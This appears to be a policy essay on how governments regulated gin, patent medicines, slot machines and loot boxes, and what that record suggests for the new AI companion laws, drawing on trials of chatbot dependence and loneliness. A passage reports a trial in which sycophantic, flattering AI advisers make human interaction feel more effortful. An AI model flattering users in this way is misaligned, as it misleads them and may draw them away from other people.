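# How societies regulated gin, patent medicines, slot machines and loot boxes, and what carries over to AI companions

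## Four earlier products, AI companions and the measures governments can use

A compulsive product is one that a substantial minority of users keep using more than they want to, despite harm to themselves. Governments have dealt with such products many times, usually when something new and cheap went on sale almost everywhere at once. Four cases left a long record of what lawmakers tried: gin in eighteenth-century England, patent medicines in the United States around 1900, slot machines, and loot boxes in video games. Since 2025, several governments have brought in laws for a newer product, the AI companion. An AI companion is a conversational AI system that keeps up a social or emotional relationship with a user over many sessions, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose.

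The companion laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work, so most of the evidence on measures like theirs has to come from older products. *Governing AI Companionship* (Wu, 2026) compares companions with social media. It finds that age restrictions carry over as far as enforcement technology allows, but that the effect of legislation against addictive design remains uncertain. It also lists problems for which social media regulation offers no model, such as the social power that companions could accumulate, and a comparison with gin will also have gaps.

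### Gin, patent medicines, slot machines and loot boxes

Before the eighteenth century poor Londoners mostly drank beer, and spirits were for the rich. London Museum's *Drinking to destruction* attributes the shift to gin largely to policy. Taxes on beer rose while taxes on spirits fell, the government banned French spirits in 1689 during a war with France, and distillers, who needed no licence, could make gin cheaply from British corn. By the 1720s London was the centre of the gin trade. A 1723 estimate put average consumption at a pint per Londoner per week. Grocers, barbers and street-sellers sold gin to men, women and children, and in the poor district of St Giles one house in five was a gin shop. Drink this strong had not been sold so cheaply before, and one advertisement reportedly promised customers that they could get drunk for a penny and dead drunk for two. Parliament passed a series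 of Gin Acts between 1729 and 1751.

Patent medicines were remedies that makers sold straight to the public under a brand name. Few were patented, because a patent required publishing the formula. They sold best in the United States in the late nineteenth century, when newspapers carried advertising to a growing urban population and doctors could cure very little. Makers promised to cure cancer, arthritis and baldness, and they could legally use any ingredient. Some of the syrups that parents gave to teething babies contained morphine and alcohol, so a family could come to depend on a drug without knowing it was in the bottle. By the 1890s, makers' advertising contracts with newspapers often included a clause that voided the deal if the state passed a law on such medicines. This gave newspapers a financial reason to oppose those laws, and many campaigned against them. Congress passed the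 first federal Food and Drugs Act in 1906.

A slot machine takes a stake, produces a random result and pays out or doesn't, with no dealer or other players. Charles Fey, a mechanic in San Francisco, built the best-known early model, the three-reel Liberty Bell, in the 1890s. The machines spread through saloons and later through casinos, clubs and pubs. On modern ones, a computer chip picks the result before the reels stop. Slot machines differ from older gambling mainly in speed. Someone with a lottery ticket may wait days for the draw, whereas a slot player waits a few seconds and can play several hundred games an hour. The size of the stake is therefore a poor guide to how much a player will lose in an evening. Someone who bets $1 a game and plays 600 games an hour, on a machine that keeps 10 percent of what players bet, loses an average of $60 an hour.

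A loot box is a video-game item, often bought with real money, whose contents depend on chance. The player might get a common costume for a character or a rare footballer for a virtual team. Loot boxes appeared in East Asian online games in the 2000s and became common worldwide in the 2010s, as publishers moved from selling a game once to selling things inside it for years. Packs of trading cards already offered random prizes for money, but loot boxes were new in putting the purchase inside a game that children were already playing, where they could buy one with a tap, sometimes on a parent's payment card.

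### How AI companions work and who uses them

An AI companion runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text in reply to text. The developer or the user writes a persona for it, with a name, a history and a way of talking. The app puts that description at the start of each conversation so that the model answers in character. The model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so the app also stores earlier messages, or notes on them, and feeds the relevant parts back in. This memory lets a character ask on Tuesday how Monday's exam went. Some apps also send unprompted messages as phone notifications, so that the character seems to have got in touch first. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California's newer law requires operators to switch off lasting memory and notifications by default for children.

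Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) names Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI among the apps built for relationships. There are hundreds more, according to The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*, and people use them as friends, mentors, therapists or lovers. Other people confide in a general chatbot instead.

Firms charge for AI companions in several ways, and the method determines whether an extra hour of conversation makes or costs them money. Character.AI sells a $9.99 monthly subscription that, according to the investment research firm Sacra, includes faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls with characters. Every reply uses computing power, so under a flat fee the heaviest users are the least profitable. With advertising, income grows with use, and *Character.AI optimizes ad monetization across 1+ hour of daily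 user engagement*, a case study by the advertising-technology company Liftoff, presents this as a selling point. Income also grows with use when firms charge by the message. Wrtn, a Seoul company that runs AI storytelling apps in South Korea and Japan, sells credits that users spend as they chat, and Sacra compares this to a game economy in which heavy users pay proportionally more. Osawa, a reporter at The Information, cites Wrtn's own figures of more than $8 million a month from fewer than 500,000 monthly users, or about $17 each.

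Character.AI moved in the same direction but still ran out of money, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Koebler (2026) reported on the court filings in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives his figures. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month. The company added advertising inside the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing had cost an average of $10 million a month in 2025. Advertising was the part that grew, rising from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). The Character.AI team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to legal, regulatory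 and operational headwinds, though by Koebler's account the company conceded in the filings that the business was unsustainable even without the lawsuits. The team hoped that a court-supervised sale would keep the platform running, and said that the company would wind it down if no suitable bid came. Two firms are too few to represent the industry, but on these numbers a companion firm that needs to cover its costs has a motive to charge in ways that reward heavy use.

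Users of AI companions are hard to count because not all of them use dedicated apps. The best American figures come from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half of them use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Four percent of all adults, or roughly ten million people, use chatbots for companionship, and 10 percent use them for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

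The figures for children are higher but less specific. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,211 Americans surveyed aged 9 to 17 had used AI in their free time, as had 36 percent of the nine-year-olds. The survey did not separate companions from other chatbots. Only 11 percent of the teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and one possible reason, according to the institute, is that they treat it as a tool, like a search engine. So 65 percent is best read as an upper limit on companion use among children, and actual use is probably well below it.

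Worldwide figures are even less reliable. Sacra and The Economist both give Character.AI 20 million monthly users, a number that dates from early 2024. DatingNews, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports that time spent on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026. But Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) gives a similar increase for generative AI apps of every kind, so DatingNews may have mistakenly applied that broader figure to companion apps. According to the same announcement, ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May 2026. If 2 percent of them treat it as a companion, they equal Character.AI's whole reported audience.

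### Six kinds of measure

Nearly everything that governments have tried on these products falls under one of six headings.

| Measure | What the government does | What the measure acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Forbids sale except by people or firms that hold a permit, which can carry conditions and which the authority can withdraw | The seller |
| Tax | Adds a charge to each unit or sale, or to the seller's revenue | The price |
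| Disclosure | Makes the seller tell buyers something, such as the ingredients or the odds of a prize | What the buyer knows |
| Age limit | Forbids sale to, or use by, people below a given age | Who can buy |
| Design rule | Requires, limits or forbids a feature of the product | The product itself |
| Ban | Forbids sale to everyone | Whether a legal market exists |

Pre-market approval, the rule for new medicines today, means that a maker may not sell a product until it has shown a regulator that the product is safe. It combines elements of disclosure and licensing. An age limit needs age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age, such as checking an identity document, estimating age from a face or using a signal from the phone. The design rules for gambling include the stake limit, which is the most a player may bet on one game, and pre-commitment, which is a limit on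 money or time that the user sets, or is given, before starting and cannot lift during use. Industries also practise self-regulation, writing and enforcing rules for their own members, sometimes in the hope of avoiding a law.

The headings overlap in practice. A very high tax, or a licence that costs more than most sellers can pay, comes close to a ban. A law that forbids one feature for one age group is both a design rule and an age limit, and several of the AI companion laws have provisions of this type.

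### The companion laws so far

New York's first AI companion law was in effect by November 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to remind AI companies of it (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026.

Both states have since gone further. On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces the parts of SB 243 that deal with minors. According to Eichen and Leong, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1. Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have only until January 1, 2027 to prepare.

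China's rules for AI companions are called the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

As of early December 2026, three of the five laws are in force, the oldest for about a year. The two newest American laws have not yet taken effect.

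### Four transfer questions

Whether a measure that worked on one product would work on another depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the new product have the thing the measure acted on?
2. Is there a point of control that sellers cannot easily bypass?
3. Where would users go instead?
4. Who would lose a benefit?

Regulators can't copy the stake limit directly because a companion has no stake. They would have to limit something else, perhaps the number of messages in an hour or the price of a credit, and find evidence for that limit. Sometimes the match is only superficial. It is easy to label a companion as software, but many users already know that it is, whereas the buyer of a soothing syrup did not know about the morphine. Sara Megan Kay, who calls a Replika character her husband, told Axios, "We're lonely, not stupid."

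A point of control is a place in the supply chain where an official can check and stop a sale. A slot machine provides one because it is a heavy object with an owner and an address. Gin had no such point while any barber could sell it. Loot boxes reach players through app stores and console makers. Companions also come mostly through app stores, which is why China's measures give the stores duties. But users can bypass the stores with a web browser. The models are also easy to obtain. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI cut its costs by switching to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files for others to run. A small seller abroad could run such models too, and so could a user with a good enough computer.

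Displacement happens when a government restricts a product and its users move to another product or an illegal seller. This can be the aim of a measure. William Hogarth sold his 1751 engraving of the horrors of Gin Lane alongside a second print, Beer Street, in which the neighbourhood thrives on beer. For the reformers, a Londoner who went from gin back to beer was a success, but one who found an unlicensed gin-seller was not. Companion users can move easily, since a persona is only a description and can be used in any chatbot. Kay started with Replika and now also uses other AI tools to talk with the same AI husband, Jack. A person who loses a companion might also turn to friends or to an app with fewer safeguards, and a restriction could do good or harm depending on which is more common.

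The question about lost benefits is included because most people who buy a compulsive product do not use it compulsively, and a measure that applies to everyone takes something away from them. The loss was small for a morphine syrup that nobody knew contained morphine. It is harder to dismiss for companions, because a tenth of American adults get emotional support or advice from chatbots, and Axios describes some users who find human company exhausting. These users may also be the most at risk. If lonely people both benefit and suffer most from companions, a regulator cannot protect one group by restricting another, and has to ask which features or how many hours of use cause the harm.

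## Showing that a product is compulsive and whom it harms

To call a product compulsive, a regulator has to show that a substantial minority of users use it more than they want to and suffer as a result. Hours of use are easy to count but are a poor sign of compulsion. A widower who talks to a companion for three hours every evening and is glad of it is not using it compulsively, but a student who meant to stop at eleven and is still typing at three may be.

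### Criteria and questionnaires

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), lists nine signs of gambling disorder. A person has the disorder if they have shown at least four of them within a year and the gambling causes distress or impairment. Most of the signs have some counterpart for AI companions, but some of the counterparts would also apply to contented users.

| Sign of gambling disorder | Counterpart for an AI companion |
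|---|---|
| Needs to bet more to get the same excitement | Needs longer or more intense conversations, though this also happens in a friendship |
| Is restless or irritable when cutting down | Is distressed when the app is down or the user tries to stop |
| Has repeatedly failed to cut down | The same, and very close to the definition of compulsive use |
| Often thinks about gambling | Weak, because people often think about their friends |
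| Often gambles when distressed | Weak, because comfort is what many users come for |
| Goes back to win back losses | None |
| Lies about how much they gamble | The same, though embarrassment gives contented users a reason to lie |
| Has endangered a relationship, job or studies | The same |
| Relies on others for money | Applies only where heavy use is expensive |

Someone may talk to a companion for longer each month, think about it often, turn to it when upset and hide it from colleagues. These are four signs of compulsive use, but the person may be happy with the arrangement. Psychologists who study online games have also had trouble telling enthusiasm from addiction. Charlton and Danforth (2007) surveyed players of one such game and concluded that frequent thoughts about the game and growing playing time were signs of enthusiasm, while conflict with the rest of life, distress on stopping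 and failed attempts to quit were better signs of addiction.

The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, in effect since 2022, uses the stricter signs. The player has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite bad consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally has to last a year. The definition sets no threshold for hours played. It looks like a better starting point for AI companions than the gambling list, because none of its three features describes a satisfied user.

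Clinicians can't interview every user, so surveys rely on short questionnaires. The usual one for gambling, the Problem Gambling Severity Index, asks nine questions about the past year, such as whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 counts as problem gambling.

Questionnaires like this can badly overcount a rare condition. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are compulsive, and that a questionnaire correctly identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 18 compulsive users and 49 others, giving a rate of 6.7 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would not be compulsive.

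Researchers do not yet have a standard questionnaire for measuring dependence on AI companions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, describes studies that treat dependence on AI as a behavioural addiction, as a form of love or as a result of low self-esteem and escapism. Results depend heavily on the scale used. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76 percent showed light to moderate dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence after a week of use and found an average of 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. The samples and thresholds differ, and a regulator would be wrong to quote the 76 percent as an addiction rate.

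Economists also test whether people endorse their own use by letting them restrict it. In an experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) offered some smartphone users a tool for setting limits and paid others to cut down. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. The same method would work on AI companions, and it would measure whether people use them more than they want to (the first half of the definition) without a list of symptoms.

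### How much the heaviest users pay

Firms' accounts can provide evidence of how concentrated spending is without relying on users' answers. If a share *p* of users supplies a share *s* of revenue, those users spend on average *s*/*p* times the mean for all users, and the rest spend on average (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*) times that mean. For example, if 2 percent of users supply 30 percent of revenue, they spend on average 0.30/0.02 = 15 times the overall mean, while the rest spend 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71 times. The average user in the first group therefore spends about 21 times as much as the average user in the second.

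Spending in real markets can be at least this concentrated. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60 percent of the British gambling industry's profits came from the 5 percent of gamblers who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. If profits are proportional to spending, those gamblers spent on average about 29 times as much as the others. Australia's Productivity Commission (2010) estimated that problem gamblers accounted for around 40 percent of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22 to 60 percent. For loot boxes, Close and colleagues (2021) combined surveys of more than 7,000 buyers and found that the top 5 percent of spenders supplied about half of the revenue, so they spent on average about 19 times as much as the other buyers.

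The British and Australian figures concern people with signs of a gambling problem, whereas the loot-box figure concerns people who spend a lot. Every market has some big spenders. A few collectors, for example, probably buy a large share of all rare books. The loot-box result is worrying because Close and colleagues also found that nearly a third of the top spenders scored as problem gamblers, and that spending did not rise with income. A regulator therefore needs both account records and questionnaire answers for the same people.

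Revenue is a weaker guide for companions, because under a flat subscription a user who sends 50 messages a month pays the same as one who sends 5,000. The ratio is still useful if *s* stands for a share of messages or hours, but regulators would have to get those records from the firms. Where users buy credits, as they do from Wrtn, the revenue ratio works as it does for loot boxes. Regulators can't tell how unequal the spending is from Wrtn's average revenue of $17 a month per user.

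### Gin and the moral-panic objection

Campaigners can make a real problem look much larger than it is. In a 1736 pamphlet against gin, the clergyman Thomas Wilson put the number of Londoners affected at 400,000. Warner (2012) points out in *Faith in Numbers* that this was about two-thirds of the city's population. In the preface to his second edition, Wilson indirectly conceded that the true number might be half that, but he left the 400,000 in the text.

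The estimate of a pint per Londoner per week was not so far off. Borsay's *Binge drinking and moral panics* puts London's output in the 1720s at around 2.5 million gallons (20 million pints) a year. For a population of roughly 600,000, that is about two-thirds of a pint each per week, if Londoners drank all of it.

Borsay reads the gin crisis as a moral panic, meaning that the media constructed it and that it got its power mainly from wider social anxieties. Georgian Londoners worried about the growth of the city, the spending of the poor, French influence and the neglect of children, and gin could stand for all of these. The most memorable figures in Hogarth's Gin Lane are bad mothers. Reformers timed the print for the opening of Parliament and priced it low so that it would sell widely. On this view, a campaign's success is poor evidence that the product is as harmful as campaigners claim.

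The same objection applies to the AI companion laws. Companions arrived when people were already anxious about children's screen time, loneliness and the power of technology companies, and much of what the public knows about them comes from a few terrible cases. But people can panic about a real problem. Borsay's own figures show that English distillers paid duty on just over half a million gallons of spirits in 1690, and that output reached 7 to 8 million gallons in the 1740s. Excise officers collected those numbers to tax gin, so the reformers could not have inflated them. The idea of a moral panic helps to explain why people became so alarmed, particularly about mothers, but it can't show how much harm gin did. For that, a regulator needs measurements from someone with no stake in the campaign. Borsay's advice on modern binge drinking also applies here, which is to separate the core of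 the problem, such as damage to health, from the worries attached to it.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

The correlation between loot-box spending and problem gambling is well established, but researchers disagree about what it means. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed more than 7,000 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Other researchers have replicated this finding many times. Garea and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of about 0.26, which means that gambling problems and loot-box spending share about 7 percent of their variance.

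This correlation could arise because loot boxes teach players to gamble, because people who already gamble like loot boxes, or because an impulsive temperament leads to both. Brooks and Clark (2023) found some evidence for the first explanation. They followed young adults for six months, and among those who had not gambled before, those who spent money on loot boxes were more likely to start. An impulsive temperament could still explain that result. Zendle (2019) found some evidence for the second. After the makers of the game *Heroes of the Storm* removed loot boxes, problem gamblers' spending in the game fell, while other players' spending did not fall significantly. That study had only 112 players.

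The second explanation, which sellers sometimes offer as a defence, does little to excuse them. If people with gambling problems supply a large part of the revenue, the product harms them whether or not it caused their problems. The direction of cause matters more when choosing how to regulate. Keeping children away from loot boxes would prevent later gambling only if loot boxes lead to gambling, but a cap on spending would protect existing problem gamblers in either case.

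### Short-term relief from loneliness

Several teams have run randomised trials of AI companions, which takes this research further than research on loot boxes. The clearest benefit is immediate relief from loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes saw their loneliness fall from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale. Loneliness fell by about as much in people who talked to another person, did not change significantly in those who watched YouTube, and rose in those who did nothing. In a further experiment, a warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, mostly because users of the companion felt heard.

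The same team ran a week-long study in which 314 people completed a daily chat. Average loneliness was 36.6 before a session and 30.7 afterwards. Loneliness also drifted down over the week, but it did the same in a control group that only answered the questions. The study is good evidence that a chat relieves loneliness, but only weak evidence that the relief builds up over days.

In longer trials the benefit mostly disappears. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Texting the chatbot improved mood compared with journaling but did not reduce loneliness any more than journaling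 did. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to three weeks of either Replika or word games and found no overall difference in loneliness or social health.

An app with a different purpose, improving well-being, had better results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to the app, Flourish, reported more positive feelings by the sixth week than a control group. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Their loneliness also fell slightly faster. This doesn't show that companions in general have the same effects.

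### Evidence of dependence

Guingrich and Graziano's trial also contains some of the best evidence that companions are not especially habit-forming. Four weeks after it ended, 22 percent of the Replika group were still using the chatbot or had kept using it for a while, compared with 62 percent of the word-game group. A product that hooked most newcomers would not produce that result. However, a product can be compulsive for a small minority even if everyone else finds it dull, and a trial with 65 people in each group at follow-up could easily miss that minority.

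Two larger trials measured dependence directly. Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or voice and on different kinds of topic. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial (coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10). These differences are small. More importantly, the researchers randomised the type of conversation but not the time spent, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness across all participants may be due to the season.

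Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing cause in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, altered a language model's internal activity to control how relationship-seeking it was, from cold and formal to warm and confiding. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised separation distress (sadness when conversations ended) by 6 points out of 100 and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6 points. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, and by the team's measurements the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level. Letting the model remember earlier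 chats made little difference to most outcomes.

The trial's main idea is that compulsion shows up as a gap between wanting and liking, as when a gambler craves the machine while enjoying it less and less. The warm models started out 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, while separation distress grew. A month of warm conversation brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health. Twenty-three percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the team treats as a signal of dependency.

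That 23 percent is not an addiction rate. Kirk and colleagues calculate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, one more person shows the pattern. Their odds ratio of 1.28 implies a rate of about 25 percent with relationship-seeking models and 21 percent with cold ones, so most of the people who showed the pattern would have done so with either. The rise in distress came mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, which is closest to real companion use, the effect was larger, with one more person showing the pattern for every 11.

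Both trials used models from 2024 and gave participants little exposure to them. Fang's participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, whereas Liftoff advertises more than an hour in its case study of Character.AI. Fang and colleagues measured problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that harms the user. After a week it averaged 1.20 on a scale that starts at 1, and people who used the chatbot for longer each day scored slightly higher at the end (a coefficient of 0.04). The average does not show how many participants, if any, had a serious problem. Researchers have shown that warm chatbots cause attachment in ordinary adults, but not how many users meet anything like the criteria for gaming disorder.

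### Time away from other people

Companions could do harm without anyone becoming dependent, if they take the place of human company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by blocking more than 30 AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average person past 4 percent of the population. They also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the block ended, although only 442 participants answered that survey.

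This is stronger evidence of cause than the correlations with time spent, but it is not really about companions, because about 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the block they asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked the chatbot. The effect did not depend on how much time participants usually spent on AI each day. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, which could have influenced their answers. The block did not improve their mood or general well-being.

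*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also from Zhao's laboratory at Stanford, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use reported less time with others in person and lower well-being. The indirect associations were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The study measured time with others in the same survey as later chatbot use, so some people may have turned to the app because they were losing friends for other reasons. The 63 percent who did not answer the second survey could also be doing better or worse than those who did.

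Loneliness and chatbot use probably each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but no significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure went on to use chatbots more. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the effects in both directions were small and similar in size, and cautioned against calling the result a spiral.

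Flattering AI may also displace human company in a subtler way, by making it seem like harder work. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on a three-week trial that assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI adviser, or to none. If flattery has this effect, counting the hours people spend together would miss part of the harm.

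### Who is at risk

People with few others to talk to seem most likely to suffer. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users who have small social networks and seek emotional support from companions. In Fang's trial, people who had used companion apps before or who trusted ChatGPT more were more dependent on it at the end. These are all correlations, so they cannot establish whether the products harm users or unhappy people are more likely to choose them.

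Some evidence points the other way. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants with poor mental health, loneliness or low self-esteem did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the rest of the chatbot group, but there were only 31 of these vulnerable participants. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student texting trial, has suggested that companions could be valuable for more isolated people such as the elderly, who have less company available than students do. This gap in the evidence matters because a rule that protects lonely young adults might also take away a housebound elderly person's main conversation of the day.

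We have better information about the size of the exposed group. In Kirk's pre-trial survey of the 2,028 British participants, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. If there are many compulsive users, most are presumably among that 4 percent. A trial that recruits from the general population will include few of them, and the effects on them will barely change its average results.

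### What is unknown about children

Several of the new companion laws are mainly about minors, the group for whom there is the least evidence. All of the trials above enrolled adults, some of them university students. Even the number of child users is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The Youth AI Safety Institute's figure for AI of any kind is lower, at 65 percent of those aged 9 to 17. The age ranges differ, but the two results are consistent only if most teenagers who use AI at all count as companion users.

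*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, calls studies that follow adolescents over time "especially limited". It describes one study in China in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI, but it surveyed them only once. Both results suggest that troubled children turn to AI, but neither rules out that AI then harms them. In online forums, teenagers have also described relying too much on Character.AI. These posts and the lawsuits over the deaths of young users are reason enough to think that severe harm can happen, but they can't show how often it does.

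Results from adults may understate or overstate the harm to children. Children have had less practice at stopping something they enjoy, and a 13-year-old who misses a year of learning to get on with classmates may lose more than an adult would. But most children see other children at school every day whether they want to or not, so an app has less chance to replace that contact.

Assigning 13-year-olds to a month of relationship-seeking AI would be hard to justify. Zhao's design is easier to defend, because researchers could recruit teenagers who already use companions and pay some of them to stop for two weeks. They would have to take care with the most attached teenagers, who might find a sudden stop painful.

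## Defining what the law covers

If a law defines a compulsive product too narrowly, sellers change the product just enough to fall outside the definition, as gin sellers did after the 1729 Act by leaving out the flavourings it named. A definition that is too broad covers harmless products as well. Their makers then have a good reason to ask for exemptions, and a badly written exemption can exempt the harmful products too.

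### Loot boxes and the elements of gambling

Laws usually define gambling by three elements: someone pays to take part, chance decides the result, and the winner gets a prize worth money. A slot machine has all three. A loot box that players buy with real money has the first two, but the prize typically exists only inside the game, and the publisher often forbids players to sell it.

Countries word these elements differently, and the wording has decided cases. In Electronic Arts' (EA) FIFA games, for example, players build a team from digital cards of footballers. The cards come in packs with random contents, which players can buy or earn by playing. Regulators and courts in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain applied their gambling laws to packs like these and came to different answers.

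Belgium's Gaming Act of 1999 covers any game in which a player commits a stake of any kind, someone can win or lose by it, and chance plays a part, even a minor one. In April 2018 the country's Gaming Commission checked four games against these elements. Players paid in euros or in game currency bought with euros, and a random draw determined what they got. The Act does not require a prize worth money, and the commission reasoned that a rare item was a gain because players valued it and publishers promoted it as valuable. It concluded that paid loot boxes in three of the games, including FIFA 18, were illegal without a gambling licence. The fourth game had already dropped them. Xiao's *Breaking Ban* describes the commission's conclusion as an opinion on existing law, backed by the threat of prosecution, and reports that many publishers ignored it.

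Dutch law requires a licence to offer prizes when chance picks the winners and the participants generally have no predominant influence on the result. The Dutch gambling regulator treated opening a pack of cards in EA's FIFA football game as a game of this kind. In 2019 it ordered EA to stop or pay penalties of up to €10 million, and a court in The Hague upheld the order. On March 9, 2022 the highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, overturned the order. The judges held that the packs are not a separate game, because most players get and open them while playing a football game that depends on skill, and the packs only add an element of chance to it. Some people sold valuable cards outside the football game, but the judges did not think this made the packs a separate game.

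The Dutch argument would have been weaker in Britain, where the Gambling Act 2005 treats a game that mixes skill and chance as a game of chance. But the British Act requires a prize of "money or money's worth". Since 2017 the Gambling Commission has held that in-game items meet this test if players can cash them out, but the prizes in most loot boxes are supposed to stay in the game. The test does apply to some third-party businesses. In 2017 two men pleaded guilty to offences over FUTGalaxy, a website where people, including children, gambled with virtual FIFA coins that they could sell for real money. In 2022 the government decided against widening the Act to cover loot boxes, partly because it feared unintended consequences.

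The British test is easy to apply, but a publisher can avoid it by forbidding resale, and resale has little to do with the harm. Zendle and colleagues (2020) found that loot-box spending was linked to problem gambling whether or not players could cash out their winnings. Belgium's definition fits that evidence better, but a gain "of any kind", read literally, might include a packet of football stickers, unless buying one doesn't count as a game.

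Even a broad definition leaves companies room to design around it. In 2019 Valve, the publisher of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, gave French players a scanner that shows what is in a box before they pay. Players have to buy that item before they can scan another box. No single purchase now depends on chance, but someone hoping for a rare item still pays again and again to see what comes next.

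### The definitions in the companion laws

For companions, lawmakers had no equivalent of the gambling test to borrow. They have written several definitions, which differ in what they look at.

California's definition depends on what a system can do. It covers AI that converses in ordinary language, adapts its human-like replies to the user and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. SB 243 introduced this wording and Adam's Law keeps it. Eichen and Leong conclude that the maker's purpose doesn't matter. A chatbot is covered if it can recall a user's past conversations and meet social needs when asked, so some general chatbots probably qualify.

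SB 243 exempts customer-service bots and video-game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. It also exempts smart speakers that neither keep up a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. According to Eichen and Leong, Adam's Law keeps these exemptions and adds others for colleges that offer a chatbot solely for education and employers that provide one to their staff.

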